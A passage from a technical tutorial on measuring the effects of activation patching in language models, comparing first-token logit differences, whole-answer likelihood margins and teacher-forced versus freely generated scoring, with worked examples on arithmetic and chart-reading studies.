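The digit-level models mostly look ahead only one digit, and they make nearly all their mistakes where that is not enough. But they still get 71% to 86% of those cases right, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so some information about the units does reach the first digit.

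Llama 3 shows the same weakness when its answers need two tokens. Baeumel and colleagues tested it on sums of six-digit numbers, whose answers it writes as two three-digit tokens. It handled sums where the carry into the first token came directly from the next digit, as in 111721+111435. When the carry started one place further to the right, as in 111382+111634, accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply.

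These results change how to interpret a component's low first-token score. In Gemma 2, patching at the "=" sign may reveal little about the units partly because the model has done little of the computation for them by then. The results also complicate the use of pairs like 598 and 602, which make $D_1$ sensitive to the units, because digit-level models are least reliable on these sums. Experimenters commonly keep only the sums the model gets right, but some of those answers will be right by chance.

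### When the first token is the right thing to score

The first-token logit difference still correctly identifies which components, at the prompt positions, make the model write 6 instead of 5. It needs only one forward pass per patch, and it keeps the advantages of a logit difference, including approximate additivity.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, explicitly defend scoring only the first token. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, using one token per digit, and gave 5% of the training sums false answers, such as 3012+2473=7143 (the true sum is 5485). The models memorised the false answers but still added correctly on new problems. Du, Mondorf and colleagues wanted to find out how the two abilities coexist.

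They give two reasons for concentrating on the first digit. First, it determines which kind of answer the model gives. When they appended the correct first digit to a memorised prompt, the model wrote the rest of the true sum almost perfectly, although it had never seen that answer in training. Second, when they patched attention and MLP outputs at each position of the prompt, the last position, the "=" sign, had the most influence.

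The first reason is convincing for their question. If the first digit settles whether the model recalls 7143 or computes 5485, it is the right place to study that choice. But the same experiment shows that the model can work out 485 after it has been given the 5, which comes after the "=" sign. At least some of the computation behind those digits probably happens at these later positions, which a first-token measure can't capture.

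The patching evidence is weaker because Du and colleagues scored each patch by the logit of the correct first digit. They compared positions in the prompt, which are the only positions that can affect that logit. The result shows that the "=" sign matters most for the first digit, but it would have been the same wherever the model computed the other digits.

Their results on attention heads fit the carry calculation. Of the four heads they found important for the first digit, two attend to the operands' thousands digits and two to the hundreds digits. Disabling the two that attend to the thousands badly damaged ordinary addition, while disabling the other two had a mild effect.

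The first digit also influences later ones in pretrained models. Baeumel and colleagues observed that a model that wrongly starts the answer to 246+155 with a 3 tends to write 391 rather than 301, which keeps the result close to the true sum, 401. So a component that changes the first digit may well change the others too, but a first-token score does not measure those changes.

A claim about how a model adds therefore needs a score that covers more than the first token of the answer. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a study of small addition models, reports separately whether the upper digits are correct and whether the whole answer is correct. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values off bar charts, scores complete answers specifically to avoid reducing a number to its first token.

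### Scoring the first digit that differs

A small change removes the collisions. The experimenter appends the digits that both answers share to both prompts, and takes the logit difference at the first digit where they part. If the answers first differ at position $j$, the measure is

$$D_j = z_{r_j} - z_{b_j}$$

with both logits taken after the prompt and the $j-1$ shared tokens.

If the base is 347+231=578 and the source is 347+230=577, the answers share their first two digits, so the prompts become "347+231=57" and "347+230=57". The model must then predict 8 in the base run and 7 in the source run. The measure is the logit of 7 minus the logit of 8, which should be clearly negative in the base run and clearly positive in the source run. The normalised effect is well defined again, and a patch that carries over the changed units digit moves it towards 1.

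The extra digits are correct for both sums, so neither run contains a false statement, and the two prompts keep the same length. But the experimenter has to reconsider where to patch, because the last position is now the 7 of "57". A patch at the "=" sign can affect the prediction only if attention heads carry its effect to that position. An experiment that always patches "the last token" will therefore patch different positions for different pairs.

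| Answers (base, source) | Digits supplied | Comparison | Digits left unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, 685 | None | 6 against 5 | Tens and units |
| 578, 562 | 5 | 6 against 7 | Units |
| 578, 577 | 57 | 7 against 8 | None |

As the table shows, the repair doesn't help with the main pair, where the score still can't distinguish a patched answer of 679 from 685. For 578 and 562, the score now covers the tens digit, but 568 would still count as 562. Supplying digits also hides any damage the patch does to them. If a patch at the "=" sign would have made the model start with a 9, the experimenter won't notice, because the 5 was supplied.

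Random pairs of three-digit answers first differ at the hundreds digit 89% of the time, at the tens 10% and at the units 1%, so the repaired measure, applied to random pairs, still mostly measures the hundreds digit. To learn about the units digit, the experimenter has to build pairs that differ only in that digit, and should report results separately for each digit position.

### The greater-than task

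Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used the same approach with GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits most such years into two tokens of two digits each. The prompt supplies the century, so the model only has to predict the last two digits, and any value above 32 makes sense.

Since many answers are acceptable, they compared sets of tokens. Their measure is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones:

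$$\sum_{y > 32} p_y - \sum_{y \le 32} p_y$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced the starting year's last two digits with 01 and fed the resulting activations into chosen paths through the network. The last four MLP layers contributed most directly to the output. When they ran the circuit they had identified on the original sentences and the rest of the model on the altered ones, the measure still reached 0.727.

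Summing over a set hides shifts in probability within the set. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score without looking at the starting year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the ending just above the starting year minus the probability of the ending just below it. An addition problem has only one right answer, so the sum reduces to a single probability and the logit difference is the better choice.

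Researchers still use this design. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include the original task and a version about prices, in which a range starts at 1165 dollars and the prompt ends after the 11 of the upper price. They found that GPT-2 small handles the two versions in much the same way, which suggests that the mechanism is not specific to years.

### The cost of keeping only convenient pairs

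An experimenter can also drop the pairs that the measure cannot handle instead of repairing the measure, but this can skew the results because the dropped pairs usually differ from the rest. Hanna and colleagues had to exclude every year that GPT-2 writes as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would never naturally produce it as 17 followed by 00. Those tend to be the years that appeared most often in GPT-2's training data. The circuit they found may well apply to those years too, but the experiment cannot show whether it does.

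In arithmetic, dropping collisions removes pairs of answers that are close together. Two random three-digit numbers are 33 apart on average if they share a first digit, and 333 apart if they don't. An experiment that keeps only pairs with different first digits will favour components that track the answer's rough size over those that track its exact value.

Stricter filters narrow the sample further. For its interventions, *Modular Arithmetic* uses pairs that share one operand and differ in every digit of the other, with no carries. The two answers then differ in every digit, so they can't collide. But among pairs of three-digit numbers with a three-digit sum, only about a third add without carries, and the filter excludes the sums in which digits interact. Du and colleagues likewise chose false answers that differ from the true sum in every digit.

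Such filters are often reasonable because they make an experiment easier to interpret. An experimenter who uses one should report how many pairs it removed, then score those pairs at their first differing digit and check whether the same components have the largest effects.

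## Scoring the whole answer by its likelihood

The logit difference at the first differing digit leaves out every digit after it. To include them, an experimenter can score each candidate answer by the probability the model gives to the complete number.

### Definitions and a worked example

Let $a$ be an answer made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, and let $x$ be one run of the model: base, source or patched. The whole-answer log-likelihood is

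$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_x(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where every probability also depends on the prompt. To compute it, the experimenter appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model, and reads the probability of each answer token at the position just before it. This is teacher forcing, in which, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) defines it, each prediction depends on a supplied prefix instead of the model's own output. Because the tokens multiply out to a single probability, $e^{S}$ is the chance that the model, sampling freely, would begin its output with exactly this answer.

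The answer margin compares the source answer $r$ with the base answer $b$:

$$M_x = S_x(r) - S_x(b)$$

Rescaling the margin as before gives the normalised restoration, which is again 0 for no change and 1 for full transfer:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{base}}}$$

The probabilities below are invented for the main pair, 579 and 685, in a model that outputs one digit per token. The patch changes the hundreds digit but affects the other digits much less.

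| Run | 6, then 8, then 5 | $S(685)$ | 5, then 7, then 9 | $S(579)$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "123+456=" | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | −9.90 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | −0.07 | −9.83 |
| Source, "123+562=" | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | −9.90 | +9.83 |
| Patched | 0.90, 0.20, 0.20 | −3.32 | 0.08, 0.90, 0.95 | −2.68 | −0.64 |

The patched margin gives an $R$ of (−0.64 + 9.83) / 19.67, or 0.47. The first-token logit difference would have given 0.76, because it counts only the switch from 5 to 6.

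In the patched run, 685 has a probability of 3.6% and 579 has 6.8%, so other outputs account for about 90%. If 7 is still the most likely digit after the 6, the model will probably write 679. The margin does not show this because it compares only two numbers, just as the logit difference compares only two tokens.

### How the margin relates to the logit difference

Suppose the two answers first differ at token $j$. Any earlier tokens are identical and follow the same context, so their log-probabilities cancel in the difference. The context is still the same at token $j$, so both log-probabilities there come from the same softmax. Its denominator also cancels, as it does for single-token answers, which leaves the logit difference $D_j$ from the previous section.

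After token $j$ the contexts are different. The model predicts the 8 of 685 after a 6 and the 7 of 579 after a 5, so these probabilities come from two softmaxes with separate denominators, $Z_t^r$ and $Z_t^b$. For answers of equal length, the full margin is

$$M = D_j + \sum_{t>j} \left[ (z_{r_t} - \log Z_t^r) - (z_{b_t} - \log Z_t^b) \right]$$

When each answer is a single token, as in Llama 3 below 1000, the sum is empty and the margin is the ordinary logit difference. For 578 and 562 in Gemma 2, the shared 5 cancels, so the margin is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7 after the 5, plus the log-probability of 2 after "56", minus the log-probability of 8 after "57". The experimenter doesn't have to handle pairs with the same first token separately.

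In the invented example, the digits contribute as follows:

| Run | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −4.58 | −2.97 | −2.28 | −9.83 |
| Source | +4.58 | +2.97 | +2.28 | +9.83 |
| Patched | +2.42 | −1.50 | −1.56 | −0.64 |

The patch raised the margin by 9.19, and 7.01 of that came from the hundreds digit. An $R$ of 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that the patch transferred about half of each digit.

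The hundreds column has the advantages of a logit difference. The other columns contain log-probabilities, which saturate near certainty, so a component that strongly supports the 8 after a 6 will barely affect the margin if other components have already made the 8 nearly certain. A rise in one of these log-probabilities is also ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a log-probability can rise either because the model raises the answer's logit or because it lowers the logits of the answer's competitors.

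### One unlikely digit can dominate the sum

Logarithms magnify changes among very small probabilities, so $S(685)$ can rise more under a patch that leaves the model's usual output unchanged than under one that changes it. For example, a patch that raises the probability of the final 5 in 685 from one in a million to one in a thousand increases $S(685)$ by 6.9, while a patch that raises the probability of the 6 from 10% to 90%, and so changes what the model usually writes, increases it by only 2.2.

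Rescaling does not remove this problem. In the example, the units digit accounts for 23% of the distance between the base and source margins. If the base run gave the 5 after "68" a probability of one in a million instead of 0.10, the units digit would account for 52%. Components that affect the units would then have much higher scores, even though the model's output in all three runs could be the same as before. Listing the contributions digit by digit, as in the table above, makes such cases visible.

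### Answers of different lengths

Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that raw log-likelihood can therefore favour short answers in multiple-choice tests.

In a model with one token per digit, if the base is 98+1=99 and the source is 99+1=100, the prompts are equally long but the answers have two and three tokens. If a patch damages the model until it gives every digit a probability of one in ten, $S(99)$ is −4.61 and $S(100)$ is −6.91. The margin is then −2.30, even though the model's output carries no information about which answer is right. With unpatched margins of −9 and +9, this patch would score 0.37, compared with 0.50 if the answers were equally long.

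A common remedy is to divide $S$ by the number of tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces model knowledge to training data, does this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* averages the token log-probabilities for the same reason. In the damaged run above, both answers then score −2.30, which gives the correct margin of zero.

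But dividing by the number of tokens favours long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the digits of 99, and 0.44, 0.99 and 0.99 to the digits of 100. The complete answer 99 is more likely, at 52% against 43% for 100. Yet 100 has the higher average log-probability, −0.28 against −0.32, because its two nearly certain zeros raise the average.

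Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, ran into this problem with English verbs. They tested whether small language models scored the correct verb form higher when the two forms differed in token count, such as "admire" (one token) and "admires" (two). Early in training, the summed score favoured the one-token plural forms, partly because those forms are more common. Dividing by the number of tokens over-corrected, and the two-token forms always scored higher.

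Other corrections also have weaknesses. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that log-likelihood still visibly correlated with length on a commonsense benchmark after being divided by the number of bytes. Qian and colleagues compared three options on classification tasks for 26 small models: no correction, dividing by the number of characters, and subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. Dividing by characters won 55% of its comparisons, a small advantage. They judged the options by how steadily the scores tracked training, so their result does not show which is best for patching.

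Two of these corrections can be ruled out for $R$ by algebra. Subtracting an answer's log-probability without the question shifts the base, source and patched margins by the same amount, so the shift cancels in $R$. Dividing by length scales every margin equally when both answers have the same number of tokens, so it also leaves $R$ unchanged. The simplest solution is therefore to choose answers of equal length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can tell the numerical precision they run at, gives all its candidate answers the same format and token length for this reason.

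#### When one answer begins another

The length problem is more serious when the short answer is the beginning of the long one, as with the earlier Llama 3 pair, 34\*17=578 and 123\*47=5781. The probability of 578 followed by 1 can't exceed the probability of 578, so the margin can never favour 5781, even in the source run.

Suppose that after "123\*47=" the model predicts 578 with probability 0.95 and then 1 with probability 0.96. The model writes 5781 about 90% of the time, but the log-probability margin of 5781 over 578 is −0.04. Including the probability that the number ends after each answer solves this. If the number ends after 578 with probability 0.03 and after 5781 with probability 0.99, the margin becomes +3.46.

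Ordinary words raise the same problem. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) discusses "mat" and "matron", where the longer word begins with the token for the shorter one, and proposes counting the space after a word as part of the word. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives a correction that multiplies a word's token probabilities by the probability that the token after the word starts a new word, then divides by the probability, given only the text before the word, that the next token starts a new word. For a number, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all the tokens that would end it.

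It is easy to leave out the ending by mistake because general scoring tools may omit it by design. Ding (2026), in *JET*, describes a system for choosing among fixed answers that omits the token that ends the model's turn. This makes no difference for answers such as "true" and "false", but it would for 578 and 5781, because the second begins with the first.

### Digits after a prefix the model would not write

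In the base run, the model has a 1% chance of starting its answer with 6. To compute $S(685)$, the experimenter still supplies the 6 and measures the probability that 8 comes next. Suppose a patch raises that probability from 5% to 50% and changes nothing else. $S(685)$ rises by 2.30 and $R$ by 0.12, but the probability that the model writes 685 rises only from 0.005% to 0.05%, and it still writes 579 about 93% of the time.

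The patch may have carried over real information about the source's tens digit, so a positive score is not necessarily wrong. But the effect lies on a path the model would take only once in a hundred attempts, so $R$ gives it more weight than it has in the model's behaviour.

### Small denominators

Like any normalised effect, $R$ is unstable when the unpatched runs have nearly equal margins. A patch that adds 1 to the margin has an $R$ of 0.05 if the unpatched margins are −9.83 and +9.83, but an $R$ of 5 if they are −0.1 and +0.1.

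*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) shows how severe this can become. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-examined a published circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages and computed the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained. The original study had reported 87%, but some individual prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands.

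Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher results when they averaged the percentages for each prompt than when they divided the average remaining difference by the average full difference. To see why, suppose one pair of prompts has unpatched margins 20 apart and the patch moves the margin by 10, while another pair has margins 0.2 apart and the patch moves it by 1. The individual values of $R$ are 0.5 and 5, which average 2.75, but dividing the total movement by the total distance gives 11 / 20.2, or 0.54.

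The ratio of totals is more stable, but it gives more weight to pairs where the model is very confident. To weight each pair equally, an experimenter can report the median of the individual values, or set a minimum distance between the unpatched margins before running any patches.

### Other ways of writing the number

A model can write the same answer as "1234", "1,234" or "one thousand two hundred thirty-four", with or without a leading space. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) introduced the general problem. "Computer" and "PC" can both be right, but they split the probability between them, so each looks less likely than the answer they share.

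Suppose the model writes "1234" with probability 55% and "1,234" with probability 40%, and a patch changes these to 15% and 80%. The total probability of the correct number stays at 95%, but $S$ for "1234" falls by 1.30. A researcher who looked only at this score would conclude that the patched component helps with the arithmetic, when it affects the punctuation.

The margin removes part of this bias. Suppose a patch makes the model put a space before its answer nine times out of ten. The probabilities of 6 and 5 straight after the "=" sign both fall to a tenth of their previous values, so $S(685)$ and $S(579)$ both fall by 2.30. The margin stays the same, by the cancellation derived above, because the space, the 6 and the 5 share a softmax. A comma comes after the first digit, where the contexts may already differ, so its effect cancels only if the patch makes a comma more likely by the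 same factor in both contexts.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures surface form competition by adding up the probability that goes to synonyms of the listed answers. It also shows that the competition cannot change which answer wins if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. That condition is enough for choosing an answer, but the competition can still distort $R$, which depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign.

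The thorough solution is to add up the probabilities of all plausible spellings before taking the logarithm. An alternative that takes less work is to put worked examples in the prompt, so that one format dominates, and then check what the model writes. Instructions alone do not always secure the intended format. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count items and return the count as four digits separated by spaces, such as "0 0 4 2". From ten items onward, three of the locally run models put the whole number in the last field, as in "0 0 0 11". These models would have given "0 0 1 1" a low likelihood even when they had counted eleven items correctly.

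Sums below 1000 are written without a comma. For larger sums, the form with commas is a likely alternative to plain digits, because text used for training often groups digits in threes with commas, as *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports.

### Averaging probabilities instead of adding logarithms

Another way to include every digit is to average the digits' probabilities. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) did this in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, a patching study of addition in Gemma 2 2B. The operands had one to eight digits, as in Sun's 2025 study of the same model. For each of the 64 combinations of operand lengths, they took 1,000 pairs of prompts with different answers and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the source prompt into the base prompt. They estimated the resulting change in the probability of the source answer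 by averaging the probabilities of its tokens over all the positions to be predicted.

That average is not the probability of the answer. If a model gives the three digits of 685 probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0, the average is 0.65, but the model will never write 685. If each digit instead has a probability of 0.65, the average is the same, but the model will write 685 about 27% of the time.

The average probability isn't dominated by a single unlikely digit. Raising the probability of the final 5 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.0003 to the average, while raising that of the 6 from 10% to 90% adds 0.27. But the average still has the defects described earlier for probability as a patching measure.

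The same invented patch from the start of this section gets very different scores:

| Score | Base | Patched | Source | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token logit difference | −4.58 | +2.42 | +4.58 | 0.76 |
| Log-likelihood of 685 | −9.90 | −3.32 | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Answer margin | −9.83 | −0.64 | +9.83 | 0.47 |
| Average token probability of 685 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Probability of 685 as a whole | 0.00005 | 0.036 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

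The log-likelihood of 685 alone is higher than the margin because it leaves out 579, whose tens and units digits are still very likely after the 5. The probability of the full number is close to zero because the patched model seldom gets all three digits right.

Averaging also complicates comparisons between short and long sums, which were the purpose of the 2024 study. Sun and colleagues found that different attention heads mattered when the operands had equal lengths, when one of them had a single digit, and when neither was true. They concluded that Gemma 2 2B switches between algorithms. In their score, however, the first digit makes up half the average for a two-digit answer and a ninth for a nine-digit one. If different heads handle different digits, the heads' relative scores will change with answer length even in a model that always adds the same way. This may not explain the whole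 pattern, but ruling it out would require scoring each digit separately.

### A study that used the margin: reading bar charts

*Inside VLM Chart Reading*, published in September 2026, uses $S$, the margin and $R$ as defined above. It studies two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, which take an image and a text prompt as input. The models had to read the exact value of one bar in a chart and return only an integer. Before patching, they answered 97.6% and 97.3% of 5,932 questions correctly, respectively.

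The researchers generated 500 simple charts with nonsense words as labels, so that the models could not predict values from general knowledge. They then made pairs by changing the height of the bar by one step on the vertical axis, doubling the axis scale, swapping two legend entries, or swapping two category labels. In other pairs, they kept the image the same and changed which bar the prompt referred to. The original version was the source and the altered version was the base, so an $R$ of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for the original value.

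They kept only pairs in which both models answered both versions correctly and the two right answers differed. This left 91% of the bar-height pairs but only 63% of the axis-scale pairs. From the remaining pairs they selected 500 for each of nine experimental conditions.

The clearest test compared two parts of the same bar. When a bar grows from 30 to 40, only the strip between those heights changes, and the body below 30 stays the same. The researchers copied the image activations for either the changed top or the unchanged body at the language model's input. For Qwen2.5-VL, they repeated the test with larger regions, in case relevant information lay just outside the original ones. The table gives the average $R$ over 500 pairs.

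| Model | Changed top | Unchanged body | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.783 | 0.328 | 0.455 (0.430 to 0.478) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, enlarged regions | 0.912 | 0.420 | 0.492 (0.470 to 0.513) |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.936 | 0.490 | 0.445 (0.420 to 0.471) |

The top had the larger effect in about 95% or more of the pairs, depending on the setting. Patch size doesn't explain this, because the body covered about twice as many image positions as the top. When the researchers kept only pairs in which the top covered no more positions than the body, the differences were nearly the same (0.449, 0.480 and 0.438).

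The result for the unchanged body is harder to interpret. The image encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture before the language model receives it, so positions in the body may carry some information about the bar's height. Some positions at the boundary may also cover a little of the changed strip. Damage could also produce an $R$ near 0.5, but it is an unlikely explanation when the two images are almost identical. Reporting $S$ separately for the two answers would distinguish transfer from damage, because transfer should raise the likelihood of the original value, while damage should mainly lower the likelihood of the altered value.

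In a follow-up experiment, the researchers swapped the legend entries and then restored the legend's activations in one layer, which brought $R$ to 0.967 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.910 in InternVL3.5. Next, in a deeper layer, they reset the activations at the data series name in the prompt to their values from the altered run, and $R$ fell to 0.541 and 0.701, respectively. Resetting other positions lowered $R$ by at most 0.035. A continuous score is useful here because a score that registered only a change of answer could have missed some of these partial losses.

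The study also partly addresses the restriction to two answers. In one experiment, the researchers took the bar height from one chart and the axis scale from another, and patched both into a third. They then scored four candidate values. The value implied by the combination was the most likely of the four in 99.6% of cases for InternVL3.5 and 90.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, whose average $R$ was 0.803. This is a useful check on the margin, but a fifth number could still be more likely than all four candidates.

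Scoring complete answers instead of first tokens matters for some pairs in this task. Of the 500 changes in bar height, 256 were by 5 and 244 by 10. Two-digit numbers that are 5 apart share their first digit half the time, as 32 and 37 do. If Qwen2.5-VL splits numbers into digits, as other Qwen 2.5 models do, a first-token logit difference would have been zero for about a fifth of the pairs, by a rough count.

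For most changes of 10, the whole-answer score probably adds little to the first-token logit difference. For example, 32 and 42 end in the same digit, and a model given either a 3 or a 4 should be nearly certain that 2 comes next, so the later terms in the margin almost cancel.

The original values ranged from 2 to 55, so this part of the study had no answers of three or more digits, where later terms contribute more of the margin. Some pairs, such as 8 and 13, have answers of different lengths, and the score does not correct for length. The researchers checked that no pair had unpatched margins within a millionth of each other, which prevents division by zero but would allow a denominator of 0.01. They did not compare $R$ with a first-token score on the same patches, or generate answers from the patched models. The differences between the top and the body of the bar are large enough that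 they would probably appear with a different measure too, but the researchers did not test this.

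## Supplying the earlier digits or letting the model generate them

The whole-answer log-likelihood scores each digit after the first using earlier digits that the experimenter supplies. In ordinary use, a model conditions on the digits it has just generated, whether or not they are correct. The same patch can give different results in the two settings because a patch at the "=" sign can affect the second digit by two routes.

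### Two routes to the second digit

Suppose an experimenter patches the "=" sign in the main pair, in a model that writes one digit per token. The model predicts the first digit at the "=" sign and the second digit at the next position, where the first digit is the input.

A patch at "=" can affect the second digit through attention. When the model predicts that digit, attention heads at the first digit's position read keys and values from every earlier position, including "=". A key determines how much attention a position gets, and a value is the information it passes on. The model computes both from the residual stream, so the patch changes the keys and values at "=" in all later layers. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes such a change as spreading vertically through the layers and horizontally into future tokens.

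A patch can also affect later digits through the text the model generates. If it changes the first digit from 5 to 6, the model then continues from a 6, and that alone may change the digits that follow. This happens without any patch when a model wrongly starts the answer to 246+155 with a 3 and goes on to write 391 rather than 301.

The attention route includes fewer heads as the patch moves deeper into the network. If the experimenter patches an MLP in layer 20, only attention heads from layer 21 onward can read the result. If the patch is in the last layer, no later heads can read it, so it can change the second digit only by changing the first.

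Any intervention early in a text can affect later tokens through the representations it alters and through the text it helps produce. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered language models by pushing their activations in a chosen direction. Across four models and five tasks, steering over a short span, sometimes only the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering at every token. They suggest that the effect lasts through both routes. Because their models generated freely, the behavioural results can't separate the two.

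### Direct and total effects

Causal mediation analysis has terms for this distinction. It measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the cause is the patch, the mediator is the first digit, and the outcome is the probability that the second digit is 8, as in 685.

Let $Y(a,d)$ be that probability when the first digit is $d$, with the patch ($a=1$) or without it ($a=0$). Let $D(a)$ be the first digit that the model itself writes. The controlled direct effect and the total effect are

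$$\mathrm{CDE}(d) = Y(1,d) - Y(0,d)$$

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(1,D(1)) - Y(0,D(0))$$

UC Davis' *Causal Mediation*, a chapter of course notes, defines the controlled direct effect as the effect when an external intervention holds the mediator at a chosen level. Teacher forcing is such an intervention. It blocks the text route by fixing the first digit, while free generation keeps both routes and gives the total effect. (These formulas assume that the model always writes its most likely digit. If it samples, the total effect is an average over the digits it might write.)

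Some work on transformers, such as *The Hydra Effect* (2023), uses "direct" more narrowly, to mean a component's effect on the output that doesn't pass through other components. The controlled direct effect of a patch at "=" also includes effects that pass through later attention heads and MLPs, and excludes only the influence of the written digit.

The probabilities below extend the invented example from the previous section, in which the patch makes the model start with 6 instead of 5.

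| Probability that 8 comes second | After a 5 | After a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| With the patch at "=" | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The direct effect is 0.03 when the experimenter supplies a 5 and 0.15 when the experimenter supplies a 6. In free generation, the unpatched model writes 5 and the patched model writes 6, so the total effect is 0.20 − 0.01, or 0.19. The direct effect is therefore 16% of the total with a 5 supplied and 79% with a 6.

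This happens because the patch and the digit interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) splits the total effect of an input change into a direct part, an indirect part and an interaction. The same algebra applies to the table. The patch alone adds 0.03, the 6 alone adds 0.04, and the remaining 0.12 appears only when both are present.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues study interactions between a component and the rest of the network. When they patched attention heads in both directions between two prompts, the rankings of the heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, but only 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. They prove that the interaction must be small if the two prompts produce nearly the same activations. This gives little assurance that the interaction is small when a written digit changes,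 because replacing a 5 with a 6 changes a whole token.

An experimenter can avoid choosing between the settings by measuring all four cells of the table, which takes four runs of the model. The units digit has four possible prefixes (57, 58, 67 and 68), so the same approach takes eight runs.

### The question that each setting answers

Teacher forcing tests whether the patched activation affects the second digit directly, rather than only through the first. Free generation measures the patch's total effect on the number the model writes. An experimenter needs the direct effect to locate the computation of the tens digit, and the total effect to predict or control the output.

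#### What the supplied digit gives away

Under teacher forcing, a later token can be easy to predict from the supplied token alone. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) copied a single hidden state from the end of one text into an unrelated prompt in GPT-J. They supplied the tokens that followed in the original text and tested whether the model could predict the next one. For example, a state taken from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" might help the model predict "York" after "New".

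But "New" makes "York" likely without any patch. Pal and colleagues therefore compared their results with a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it and was right 20.1% of the time. Their best method, which used a trained prompt, was right more than 48% of the time at some layers, so the hidden state carried information about later tokens. The equivalent control in arithmetic is an unpatched run with the same digits supplied, shown in the top row of the table above.

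Supplied digits can also reveal part of the calculation. In 347+255=602, the tens digits add up to 9, so the 0 in the answer shows that the units produced a carry. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (2026) tests whether a model represents an intermediate result while predicting the units digit. Because the supplied tens digit depends on the carry or borrow from the units, the paper adds a stricter check that allows for this.

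#### Effects that teacher forcing hides

Supplying the earlier text prevents a patch from affecting the answer through that text, which can make an important part of the prompt look irrelevant. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", which Qwen2.5-7B solves by writing out intermediate steps. They patched the hidden states for one equation and four layers at a time, supplied the text of the steps, and let the model generate only the target token.

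Patching the later steps often changed the final answer to that of the source problem, while patching the original problem had only a limited effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model computes the answer while writing the steps, rather than beforehand.

That conclusion fits the direct effect they measured. The total effect of patching the problem could be much larger, because in free generation the patch might change the steps and therefore the answer. Kudo and colleagues say that how the problem influences the steps is outside their scope. They contrast their method with an experiment by Kyle Cox, in which the model generated its reasoning freely after the intervention.

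Teacher forcing also hides early mistakes. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for model editing, which changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a question. They tested five editing methods on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions, varying only whether the model received the correct earlier tokens or its own. The table gives the share of answer tokens that were correct when the prompt included task instructions.

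| Editing method | Correct tokens supplied | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| GRACE | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The gap depended on the prompt. When the prompt was just the question, as it was during editing, four of the methods lost less than four percentage points and WISE lost about 14. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to errors that cascade once the model conditions on its own output, and advise against teacher forcing in tests of editing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core metric for the same reason.

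The gap can be larger for long outputs, where errors have far more room to accumulate than in a three-digit answer. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) used teacher forcing to find 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B might have memorised, then let the model generate 20 tokens of each from the opening alone. Only 634 passages (9.3%) passed the second test, partly because its threshold was stricter. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.41, although selecting passages with high teacher-forced scores probably lowered it.

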